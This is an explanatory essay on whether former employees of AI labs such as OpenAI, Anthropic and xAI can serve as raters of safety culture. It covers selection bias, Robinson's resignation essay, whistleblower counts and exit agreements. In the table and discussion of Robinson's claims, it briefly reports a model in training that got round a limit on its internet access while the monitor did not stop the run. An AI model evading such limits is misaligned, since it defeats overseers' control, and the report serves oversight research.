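# Using former AI lab employees as raters of a lab's safety culture

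## What former employees can and cannot report about safety culture

Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with speed, money or status. The term came into use after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when an International Atomic Energy Agency advisory group used it in explaining the disaster. Nuclear, aviation and oil companies have since tried to measure their own safety cultures. Safety culture is now also a concern at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Asking former employees is one of the few ways outsiders can learn what happens inside these companies.

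Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is how staff perceive safety at one time, and surveys measure it, typically with questions such as whether a manager would delay a launch over a safety problem. The answers can shift within a week if there is a bad incident or a good speech. Culture changes more slowly, and it shows in what people do when a launch date arrives before a test is finished. Former employees can describe the climate only as it was when they left, but they may be able to draw on years of decisions to describe the culture.

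### Why an anchor is wanted

A survey score or an outside expert's grade means little until someone has checked it against a more trustworthy measure, called an anchor (or, in psychology, a criterion). On building sites, the anchor can be injuries. If a culture questionnaire works, crews with bad scores should get hurt more often in the following years.

AI labs have had too few severe accidents for their accident records to show which has the better safety culture. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab with a weak safety culture has a severe accident at an average rate of 0.1 a year, and a lab with a strong one at half that rate. If accidents occur independently, then after ten years the weak lab has the worse record only about 47% of the time. The two labs tie about 35% of the time, mostly at zero, and the strong lab has the worse record the remaining 18%. No AI lab has stayed recognisably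 the same company for anywhere near ten years. Smaller incidents are more common, but the number a lab reports depends on how hard it looks and how freely it discloses, so a careful lab may well report more of them.

Former staff are one candidate to fill the gap, and analysts could use them either as an anchor or as one indicator among several. Say, again with invented figures, that current staff give their lab 7 out of 10 for safety culture and a panel of former staff gives it 4. If the panel is the anchor, the survey of current staff is three points too high, and an analyst would mark down the next survey accordingly. If the panel is only one indicator, the analyst has to find out why the scores differ. Current staff may be loyal or afraid, and former staff may be bitter or may remember a company that has since changed. Errors are also harder to notice in an anchor. If the panel scores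 everything two points too low, every measure that analysts tune to it will be two points too low as well, so comparing the measures with one another won't reveal the error.

### Testimony and ratings

Testimony is what a former employee says in their own words in an essay, interview, court statement or complaint. A rating is a score on a fixed scale in answer to a fixed question, such as "In your last twelve months, how often did a launch wait for an unfinished safety test, from 0 (never) to 10 (always)?"

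People who testify choose their own subject, so they can bring up things that no questionnaire writer thought to ask about, but this also makes their testimonies hard to compare. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human goals), resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 and called its culture broken. Nobody can tell from these two statements whether the culture got worse in between, or by how much. A researcher could assign each statement a number, but those would be the researcher's ratings, not Leike's or Robinson's.

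No published study appears to have collected structured ratings of safety culture from former staff of AI labs. The available evidence is a growing body of testimony. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people publicly leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within one week of February 2026. The nearest thing to a panel is a set of interviews that New York Magazine published on October 5, 2026, with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article on those interviews, describes people who left in different years and for different reasons, from fear of losing control of the technology to objections to military work. Such interviews have no common scale, so using former staff as an anchor would require an instrument that, as far as the published record shows, nobody has built.

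Former employees are useful raters mainly because they had inside access. They sat in the meetings and remember how launch decisions were made, and they have less to fear than current employees from the managers who made them. But there are few of them, and they decide for themselves whether to take part, so those who speak may not resemble those who leave quietly. Contracts may still restrict what they can say, and their knowledge starts to go out of date the day they leave.

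Former employees also have limited access to information, which is easy to forget when they speak as insiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI (AI that matches people across most mental work). He could only suspect that the other safety researchers who had resigned shared his reasons. A former employee's account of what happened in his own team deserves more trust than his account of why his colleagues left.

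### David Robinson's essay, statement by statement

On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson, who had recently resigned. In The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a Reuters report, Robinson said he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its preparedness framework (the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models) and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. These reports describe how dangerous the company's tests found each new model to be. His knowledge was recent, since he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency on September 10, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay and the reactions to it. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and wrote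 that the decision to speak out was his alone.

An essay like this mixes reports of observed events, judgements of culture, forecasts and recommendations. The table sorts the main statements by type. Most are taken from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which has the longest quotations in English.

| Robinson's statement, in paraphrase | Kind | What would test it |
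|---|---|---|
| A model in training got round a limit on its internet access; the monitor alerted staff but did not stop the run | Event | System logs, the company's incident report |
| He never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe | Event | Staff records |
| He and his colleagues were sprinting and seldom had the chance to consider big changes | Event | Calendars, planning documents, colleagues' memories |
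| OpenAI does not reach the level of care that he believes it needs | Judgement | Independent answers from people with similar access |
| Trial and error guarantees periodic failures | Forecast | A date and a threshold, then waiting |
| Danger grows as models get smarter while alignment remains unsolved | Forecast | The same |
| AI companies should run like nuclear plants or busy airports | Recommendation | Evidence that the practices work and would transfer |
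| Stronger incentives for safety should come from outside the company | Recommendation | Labs' conduct before and after outside rules |

The internet-access failure is the most alarming item on the list and probably the least useful as testimony. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), another Chinese account, points out that OpenAI had reported the failure itself, so anyone could cite it without having worked there. Retellings also add details. In 华尔街见闻's version, staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm, but that article mixes the essay with its writer's own commentary. A checker would want the log, or at least OpenAI's report, before attributing the two-and-a-half-hour figure to Robinson.

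Robinson's remark about his colleagues is better testimony because it comes from his own working life. It is still weaker than it sounds, since a large company may employ a former reactor engineer he never met. Staff records could show whether the company had such a person, but not whether that person had any power to stop a launch, which matters more for culture.

The 12 launches would be even more useful. An interviewer could take Robinson through them one at a time and ask which tests were unfinished on the planned date, who knew, and whether the date moved. The answers would give a count out of 12 that could be checked against launch records.

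The first problem with Robinson's judgement is deciding what it is. The famous phrase is in the title, and magazine editors often write titles. In the essay itself, Robinson writes in more measured terms that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed." Two people can agree on every event and still disagree about that sentence, because one compares OpenAI with a nuclear plant and the other with an ordinary software company. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson also called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. On a rating form, he might therefore give a high mark to "my colleagues care about safety" and a low one to "the company takes enough care". A study that included only the first statement would record him as a satisfied employee.

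A judgement carries more weight when people with similar access reach it independently. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after nearly nine years, said that Robinson's core criticism was right and that safety practices which worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Achiam was well placed to know, so his support matters, but he was responding to Robinson's essay and the two are not independent raters. Robinson also went beyond his own access when he wrote that AI companies in general were not "nearly careful enough". He could draw on three and a half years of working at OpenAI, but for its rivals he had mostly information that outsiders can also read, such as Anthropic's admission that a configuration error had switched off some of its safeguards.

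Forecasts need enough detail to be scored. "Guarantees periodic failures" has no date or size, so almost any future would fit it. A scorable version, invented here as an example, might be "OpenAI will report another training run that escapes its network limits by April 1, 2027; probability 80%." One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Robinson would score 0.04 if OpenAI reported such a run by that date and 0.64 if it did not.

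He also claimed that the scale of the failures is growing. Incident counts alone cannot test this, because OpenAI is now searching much harder than before. Bot Mutiny reports that the company is reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its AI agents, which costs more than $500,000 a day. A search of that size will turn up old incidents as well as new ones, so a fair test would date each incident by when it happened and compare periods that OpenAI had searched equally well.

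Even a forecast that comes true may be weak evidence about a lab's safety culture, because more capable models could cause bigger failures at a careful lab too. 虎嗅网 reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, described being frightened by the models due to be trained next. That statement is about the technology, and someone at a lab with an excellent safety culture could say the same. Anyone coding testimony for safety culture should leave such statements out of the score.

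Robinson's recommendations depend more on the forecasts than on anything he saw at work. According to 凤凰网, he quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, on the real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson reasons that if Christiano is right, a company may get no second chance after a mistake, and the time for trial and error is over. He concludes that labs should learn from industries that plan for human error and develop a new science of alignment before they build much stronger systems. A reader who doubts Christiano's forecast could therefore reject these recommendations even if they believe Robinson's account of events.

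Another question is whether aviation's safety methods would work for AI. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works at OpenAI, replied that aviation learned its safety lessons slowly and through heavy losses, and that there isn't time to learn as slowly with AI. That could be a reason to adopt aviation's lessons now or to doubt that they will fit. Robinson's years at OpenAI help him judge practical questions, such as which reviews staff could realistically carry out before a launch, but they give him no special knowledge of whether aviation's methods would prevent a loss of control.

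OpenAI's reply also mixes different kinds of statement. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This claim about events has some support, since Constantin reported that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. One withheld model is evidence that the company sometimes stops, but it cannot show how staff handled the 12 launches Robinson worked on. Pusateri also said that OpenAI makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, which is a judgement from a party with an obvious interest in the answer. The rest of the reply lists ongoing work on security, training, outside evaluation and live monitoring, which outsiders can check in time.

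The reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, doesn't dispute any of the events Robinson described. The disagreement is over how much care is enough. The most useful evidence on that question would come from other people who worked on the same launches, but most of them have said nothing in public.

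## Who leaves, who speaks and who is missing

The few former employees whom outsiders hear from differ from the rest of a lab's workforce because of two selection effects. The first is selection into leaving, which is how people who leave differ from people who stay, and the second is selection into speaking, which is how leavers who speak differ from those who stay silent. Outsiders hear from Robinson because he left OpenAI and spoke publicly. This group of speakers excludes anyone who worked on the same 12 launches and is still at OpenAI, as well as anyone who left without speaking publicly.

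### How silence shifts an average

Suppose that each leaver $i$ would give the lab a rating $y_i$ if someone asked, and has a probability $p_i$ of speaking up unprompted. The average among those who speak will then be close to

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i \, y_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

This is a weighted mean, and the weights are people's chances of speaking. Someone who is six times as likely to speak counts six times as much. If everyone has the same chance, the weights cancel out and the speakers' mean is right on average, however few of them there are. The mean is biased when people's willingness to speak is correlated with their opinions.

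Suppose that, of 100 people who have left a hypothetical lab, 40 would rate its safety culture 2 out of 5 and 60 would rate it 4, so the true mean is 3.2. If 30% of the critics speak but only 5% of the satisfied leavers do, the ratings come from 12 critics and 3 satisfied people, and their mean is 2.4. That is 0.8 points too low, even though nobody has lied or exaggerated.

More ratings wouldn't correct the mean. If the lab had 1,000 leavers with the same mix of views and the same speaking rates, 150 would speak and their mean would still be 2.4. The margin of error would shrink, so an analyst would become more confident in the wrong number. Someone who knew the two speaking rates could correct for them by dividing 12 by 0.30 and 3 by 0.05, which recovers the original 40 and 60. But nobody can know those rates without finding out what the silent people think.

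An analyst can calculate worst-case bounds on the mean without guessing how the silent leavers would have rated the lab, because ratings run from 1 to 5. The 15 speakers contribute 36 points. The true mean is 1.21 if all 85 silent leavers would have given a 1, and 4.61 if they would all have given a 5. The actual value of 3.2 falls between these bounds, but so do most of the possible values.

The width of that range is the silent share times the length of the scale, here 0.85 × 4, or 3.4 points. If 15% of leavers speak at each of two labs, and all of them give a 1 at the first lab and a 5 at the second, the first lab's true mean could be anywhere from 1.0 to 4.4 and the second's anywhere from 1.6 to 5.0. The ranges overlap even in this extreme case. With equal response rates, they can separate only if more than half the leavers at each lab respond, so at lower rates any ranking depends on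 assumptions about the silent leavers.

The same formula can account for who leaves if each weight is the chance of leaving multiplied by the chance of speaking after leaving. Suppose the invented lab also has 400 people who stayed, with a mean rating of 3.9. The mean for everyone is then 3.76. The 15 speakers' mean is 1.36 points below that, compared with 0.8 points below the mean for all leavers.

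This larger gap may not all be error, though. Some people leave because they watched a launch go badly, and their low ratings reflect information that colleagues in other departments never had. Averaging their ratings with those of 400 people who weren't involved in the decision would dilute the best evidence available. The analyst has to decide in advance whose opinion the rating should represent. "Everyone who left in 2026" and "everyone who took part in a launch decision" are both defensible choices, but they will give different numbers.

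### Evidence from hospitals and employer reviews

Decades ago, hospitals that used exit interviews to learn why nurses resigned had the same problem of hearing only from people who left. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* (1981) compared exit interviews with a panel study in the same population of hospital nurses during one year. In the interviews, nurses who were resigning gave their main reasons in their own words. The panel study followed nurses over time, compared those who resigned with those who stayed, and tried to predict who would resign. The exit interviews had no comparison group and no baseline from before the resignations. The paper concluded that causal claims based on them alone were "overly simplistic and misleading for management purposes". The panel study was more informative, but its implications for hospital managers were more complicated.

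Comparing people who leave with people who stay helps show whether a complaint explains who leaves. Suppose 70% of departing nurses complain about night shifts, and so do 70% of the nurses who stay. The complaint then doesn't explain who leaves, but a manager who heard only from the departing nurses might conclude that night shifts drive people out.

Exit accounts are better evidence of what a workplace is like than of why people left it. Suppose that most people leaving a lab describe rushed launches, and most people still there do too. Rushed launches would then be a poor explanation of the departures, but the evidence that launches are rushed would be stronger, because both groups report it. Exit accounts still need to be compared with surveys of current employees, though those surveys have a survivor effect because some dissatisfied employees have already left.

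The best evidence on who chooses to speak comes from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers from one to five stars. Some visitors post a review unprompted, while others post one because the site requires it before they can read more than three pieces of content. Marinescu, Klein and colleagues used this rule in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews* to compare volunteers with people prompted to review. They analysed 188,623 American reviews of current employers from 2013 to 2016, adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and industry.

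Volunteers were 1.4 percentage points more likely than nudged reviewers to give one star, 4.3 points more likely to give five, and less likely to give a rating in between. Because the two extremes partly offset each other, the volunteers' mean was only 0.035 stars higher, but that was enough to change rankings. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the nudged reviews and below it in the voluntary ones, and investment banking and insurance also swapped places. AI labs whose true scores are close together could swap places just as easily.

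Even the nudged reviewers had chosen to visit the site, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 639 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They randomly assigned some participants to review their main employer or lose their 20-cent fee, and let others decline without losing it. Nobody in the first group refused, so its ratings show what reviews look like when everyone answers. The voluntary reviews were again more extreme, according to the published version, *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*.

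These are ratings of current employers by ordinary workers, so the sizes of the effects won't carry over to former AI researchers judging safety, and the direction may not either. A very satisfied employee can post five stars on Glassdoor in a minute. A former lab employee who thought the launches were careful enough has little reason to write an essay about it, and a magazine has little reason to print one. If the most satisfied people are mostly missing, public testimony will lean towards the critics, as in the invented lab above. This is a guess about motives, and contracts that penalise criticism would have the opposite effect.

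### Who leaves AI labs

OpenAI in 2024 is the clearest case of selection in who leaves a lab. Kokotajlo, a former employee, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 remained that August. If his count is right, nearly half the group had left within months.

Most OpenAI employees stayed after the board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all employees signed a letter supporting him, which inadvertently gave outsiders a staff list. Sherwood News had a data company match 702 signatories to public employment records for its article *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*. By September 2024, only 41 of them, about 6%, had left. For comparison, SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, puts attrition among engineers at 12 large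 technology companies at about 9%.

The employees most unhappy with Altman were presumably the least likely to sign the letter, but their absence from the list can't account for the difference. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees at the time, so about 68 did not sign. Even if all of them had left, the company-wide figure would rise only to about 14%, far below the safety group's 47%.

Safety researchers would make up a far larger share of a panel of OpenAI's 2024 leavers than they did of the company. These researchers knew the most about safety decisions and probably had the strictest standards, which would affect their judgements more than their accounts of events. Kokotajlo said he had friends who had stayed at OpenAI and were still working on AGI safety there.

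Departures also cluster around reorganisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists three safety-related teams that OpenAI closed between May 2024 and February 2026. It also reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving as the company merged safety with research. Five people from one dissolved team will tend to describe the same last few months and the same manager, so their ratings are not independent.

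More recent figures cover whole labs and don't single out safety staff. SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many new hires were still at each company two years later. Its 2026 report doesn't update the figures for each lab. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) contains newer data from Zeki, a firm that tracks researchers and engineers through public information and counts how many people a lab hires for each one who leaves.

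| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new, and its Meta figure covers the whole company, not just the AI staff.

The last column reflects how fast a lab hires as well as how many people leave, so it is easy to misread as a measure of loyalty. If two labs with 1,000 staff each lose 100 people in a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 1,000, their ratios are 2 and 10, although staff are equally likely to leave either. According to Nolan, Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has been growing by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%, so some of the gap between 22 and 2 comes from hiring.

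Fast growth also limits the pool of potential raters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's November 2026 estimate that the median Anthropic employee has been at the company for about nine months. Many staff have hardly had time to become disillusioned, let alone leave. A panel of former employees would be small relative to the company, and some members would remember it when it was much smaller.

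These numbers can't be read as judgments of safety, because people also leave for many other reasons. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) lists pay, shares in companies that may soon go public, access to computing power and influence over what gets built. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a startup she had co-founded, saying the role was hurting her health, and was reported within days to be rejoining OpenAI. At DeepMind, current and former staff told Nolan about rivals' cash offers and low morale, and one former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly building products for Google.

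People who leave for a better offer may have no complaint about safety, or may have one and never mention it. Either way, they are unlikely to appear in a collection of resignation letters. They may also be the most useful people to ask, because they didn't leave over safety.

### Who speaks, and about which lab

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns, has published 22 cases selected from more than 70. It last updated its findings in March 2026. Six cases have named whistleblowers, and 16 rely mainly on anonymous sources. Only one of the named cases, that of Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter, involves OpenAI or DeepMind. The other five concern Tesla, Microsoft, Facebook and Google (two cases).

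The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026 and are closer to the subject. AIWI's summary attributes six of them to OpenAI and five to xAI, but the entries in its *Anonymous Sources* label seven cases OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. DeepMind has none. OpenAI and xAI have the most cases on either count, but this doesn't show that they have the worst safety cultures.

The cases differ in their sources and in their relevance to safety culture. One rests on a single person familiar with OpenAI's search for leakers, and another on more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Several cases, such as the one about the slow progress of OpenAI's Stargate data centre project, have little to do with safety culture. Some sources never worked at a lab. The case about xAI's Pentagon contract relies on a former Pentagon official, and the one about subpoenas that OpenAI sent to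 its critics draws partly on the leaders of the nonprofits that received them.

Headcount doesn't explain the pattern well. DeepMind began the period of rapid growth with far more research staff than OpenAI or Anthropic, so if cases followed size, DeepMind should have several. A proper comparison would divide each lab's cases by the number of people, including contractors, who worked there during those 12 months, but the collection doesn't have those figures.

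Press attention probably explains more. AIWI says most of these disclosures reached the public through journalists, and it built the collection from public reports. A worried employee at a famous company has more reporters to choose from, and a reporter with a tip about Altman or Elon Musk can get it published more easily. Counting everything the same news outlets published about each lab would test this explanation. OpenAI has about 44% of the anonymous cases, and if it also received about 44% of the general coverage, its lead would not be evidence about its culture.

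How easily a lab's employees can speak may raise or lower its count of anonymous cases. In one of the cases, OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents to work out who could have leaked information to the press. A tool like that would probably frighten some sources into silence and make OpenAI's total too low. Openness can also lower the total. Fortune (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned about the dangers of AI, two current employees publicly backed some of what he said. One of them, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. At a more secretive lab, that remark might have reached the public as an anonymous leak. A lab could therefore have no anonymous cases because it is careful, because its employees speak openly, because they are afraid to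 speak, or because reporters have little interest in it.

Well-known whistleblower cases are also selected by outcome, because a complaint that nobody noticed is unlikely to become one. AIWI reports that all six of its named cases affected the company, if only by increasing public scrutiny, but this selection makes the finding less encouraging.

So the totals can't be used to rank the labs, and DeepMind's zero is the least informative of them. Individual cases are much more useful. More than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X, who also disclosed internal documents, said the safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days. A checker can compare claims like these with payroll records and test logs, however many other cases there are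 about the same lab.

Far more former employees have stayed silent than have spoken. AIWI's announcement of the collection cites a LessWrong post that counted more than 500 former OpenAI employees under non-disparagement agreements. The same announcement names five former OpenAI employees who publicly backed Right to Warn, less than 1% of that count, though many others have since spoken elsewhere. Even if 50 of 500 had given a rating, the worst-case range for the average rating would be 3.6 points wide on a five-point scale.

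### Starting from a list of everyone who left

The remedy is for researchers to choose whom to ask instead of waiting for people to come forward. A researcher picks a lab and a period, such as 2026, and builds a roster of everyone who left during it, with their team, role and dates of employment. They then invite a random sample from the roster and publish the response rate along with the result.

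No outsider will get a complete list of a lab's former employees. LinkedIn misses people who never update their profiles. Author lists work well for researchers. Zeki, for example, found that 13 of the 29 people listed as authors on DeepMind's AlphaFold2 paper had left. But author lists miss almost everyone else, and Zeki's data exclude managers, executives and non-technical staff, some of whom decide when a model launches.

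Combining lists of leavers captures more of them, and the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many people are missing from both. If one list has 80 leavers, another has 50, and 40 names are on both, the estimated total is 80 × 50 / 40, or 100. The two lists together contain 90 names, so about 10 people are on neither. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Well-known researchers tend to be on every list, so the real number missing is probably higher.

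Sampling by team keeps a large department's replies from obscuring a small one's. In another invented example, 20 of 100 leavers come from safety teams and 80 from elsewhere. The researcher invites all 20 safety staff and a random 40 of the others. Fifteen safety staff reply, with a mean rating of 2.5, and 20 of the others reply, with a mean of 3.5. Averaging all 35 replies produces 3.07, but this gives the safety teams too much weight. Weighting each group by its share of the leavers gives 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 3.5, or 3.3.

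The response rates are 75% and 50%, and the worst-case range now runs from about 2.2 to 4.0, before allowing for sampling error among the 80. That is still wide, but about half as wide as the range from the 15 volunteers. Weighting has corrected only the imbalance between teams, so if critics within each team were keener to reply, that bias remains.

Without a roster, there is no response rate to report. AIWI also runs an anonymous survey open to all current employees of six companies, and checks that respondents are genuine partly by asking about details only insiders would know. It says it doesn't compare or rank companies. An open invitation may be good enough for learning about barriers to speaking up, but the survey couldn't support a score for each lab because respondents don't have to name their employer.

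Payment can persuade some people to respond who would otherwise ignore the invitation. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, 66.7% of participants agreed to review their employer when they had a free choice and no incentive. Offering an extra 15 cents raised that to 83.9%, while an extra 5 cents made no noticeable difference. Former lab employees will need a larger payment, and those with a fortune in shares may not care about any fee a researcher can afford.

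Appealing to former employees' sense of duty is a riskier way to recruit them. Marinescu and colleagues found that asking people to help others by writing a review made their ratings harsher, even when they had no choice about writing one. An invitation that begins "help the public understand the dangers of AI" could therefore lower the scores former employees give.

Some people will not answer whatever the incentive. The researcher can pick ten of them at random and try much harder to reach them, with phone calls and introductions from former colleagues. If most of the ten respond and their ratings resemble the earlier ones, the worst-case range is probably too pessimistic. If their ratings are a full point higher, the earlier replies came mostly from critics, and the researcher should raise the published score.

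## What contracts and law keep former employees from saying

Some former employees stay silent because they have nothing to report, and others because they signed a contract that restricts what they can say. Several kinds of contract terms can do this, and each removes a different part of the evidence about safety culture.

| Term | What it does | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure | Forbids revealing confidential information | Accounts of internal events, such as which tests were unfinished at a launch |
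| Non-disparagement | Forbids criticism, even if it is true or rests on public facts | Low ratings and critical judgements |
| Equity terms | Let the company cancel a person's shares or block their sale | Nothing outright, but speaking may cost a fortune |
| Mutual non-disparagement | Stops the company and the leaver from criticising each other | The same criticism, probably from senior people with the power to negotiate |

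Non-disparagement clauses distort an average rating the most because they block only negative ratings. A former employee bound by one can publish a score of 5 out of 5 but not a score of 1. Non-disclosure clauses formally cover favourable and unfavourable facts equally, so they mainly reduce the detail a study can collect. For example, a former employee may be free to call the lab's launches careless but not to describe any of them.

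In practice, non-disclosure terms may silence more people than non-disparagement clauses do. Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's exit papers and now runs METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made this point in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Confidentiality already covers nearly everything a former employee might criticise, because they saw it at work. A non-disparagement clause restricts them further only when their criticism rests on public information. So a company can drop the clause, as OpenAI did, and still leave former staff unable to describe most of what they know.

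### OpenAI's exit papers

From at least 2017, according to the same post, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life. It covered disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and anyone who broke it was liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer. Another clause required signatories to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", so outsiders could mistake their silence for contentment.

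For people who joined after OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, the agreement also put their equity at risk. Much of their pay came as units in the company, and these had already vested, meaning the employees had earned them. Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, revealed the arrangement in May 2024. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, she wrote that departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign the agreement, or signed it and later broke it.

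Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left in April 2024. AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Unlike people who had signed, he could talk about the papers, and the public learned of the clause from him.

OpenAI's position then changed within a week:

- On Saturday, May 18, Altman wrote that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the statement.
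- On Wednesday, May 22, Vox published leaked company documents. They showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported.
- On Thursday, May 23, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so. It also dropped the non-disparagement wording from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

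Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's equity could be true without making the threat any weaker, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Piper also reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees seven days to sign, though their original contracts allowed 60. When some of them objected to the threat of cancellation, the company warned that it could exclude them from future share sales instead. Because OpenAI was a private company, former employees excluded from those sales had no easy way to sell their units.

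The release left some doubts. Barnes received an email releasing her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms but not from the rest of the agreement. She was unsure of the email's legal status, because the original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. OpenAI told others by email that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is arguably weaker than a release because it only describes the company's plans. One early employee noticed that he was free to criticise OpenAI but apparently still forbidden to mention that the agreement existed. He asked the company for permission to disclose it, and the company agreed.

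### The list of people who said they were free

Within days of the release, *Non-Disparagement Canaries* published a spreadsheet of former OpenAI staff and asked anyone who was free of the agreement to say so. The idea came from the warrant canary, a notice on a company's website stating that it has never received a secret government demand for data. If a demand comes, the company takes down the notice, and readers can infer why. Each person on the OpenAI list who reported being free was supposed to make the others' silence more noticeable.

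Only five people had publicly reported a release when the post appeared. AIWI's count of 500 former employees who are bound also comes from the post, which says only that they may have signed. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Safety Institute and two others got in touch to say they had never signed, and their names were removed from a list of people in influential policy and safety jobs.

An entry on the list is good evidence that the person is free. How much a missing entry shows depends on how many free people bother to post. Let $b$ be the share of former staff who are still under the agreement and $q$ the chance that a free person posts, and assume that nobody still under the agreement does. The chance that a silent person is still under it is then

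$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)(1-q)}$$

Suppose 5% of former employees are still bound by the agreement. If 90% of those who are free say so publicly, a silent person has a 34% chance of being bound, so silence is informative. If only 1% say so, the chance is 5.05%, barely above the original 5%. If five out of 500 people have publicly said they were released, the list can't show whether OpenAI released only those five or released nearly everyone and 1% of them said so.

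Piper's evidence was better because she had spoken to people privately. She wrote in the comments that about half a dozen former employees had talked to her before the release, and that all of them told her afterwards that OpenAI had released them. If OpenAI had released a random half of its former staff, the chance that six out of six sources were released would be less than 2%. If it had released 90%, that chance would be about 53%. Her sources are therefore strong evidence against the suspicion that most people were still under the agreement, but they could easily have missed a minority who were.

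Piper also described who might be in that minority. People who signed before 2019 didn't reliably get the email, though they could get a release by asking. People with mutual agreements were still bound by them. She named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as one of these people, and said the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic probably were too. If she was right, some of the people who knew most about the leadership's decisions were still restricted.

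Former employees who were free to speak had ordinary reasons not to post. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had received a release, suggested that some were still deciding what to say, some did not want their names attached to a controversy, and most did not want to criticise the company anyway. Barnes said that the risk to her equity had never affected her decisions. She worried more about informal pressure, which a release letter does not remove, such as a lab becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there.

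### What happened when three states narrowed these agreements

The OpenAI case shows that contracts can keep people quiet, but not how much they change an average rating. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) provides the best evidence on that. It examines what happened to Glassdoor reviews after California, New Jersey and Illinois limited what employers could make workers keep secret. It treats non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses together, since employers often put both in the same document.

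The three laws differed in strength. California's, which took effect on January 1, 2019, covered all unlawful acts in the workplace, named non-disparagement agreements, and applied to agreements workers had already signed. New Jersey's took effect in March 2019 and covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Illinois's took effect in January 2020 and applied to new agreements that employers made a condition of the job.

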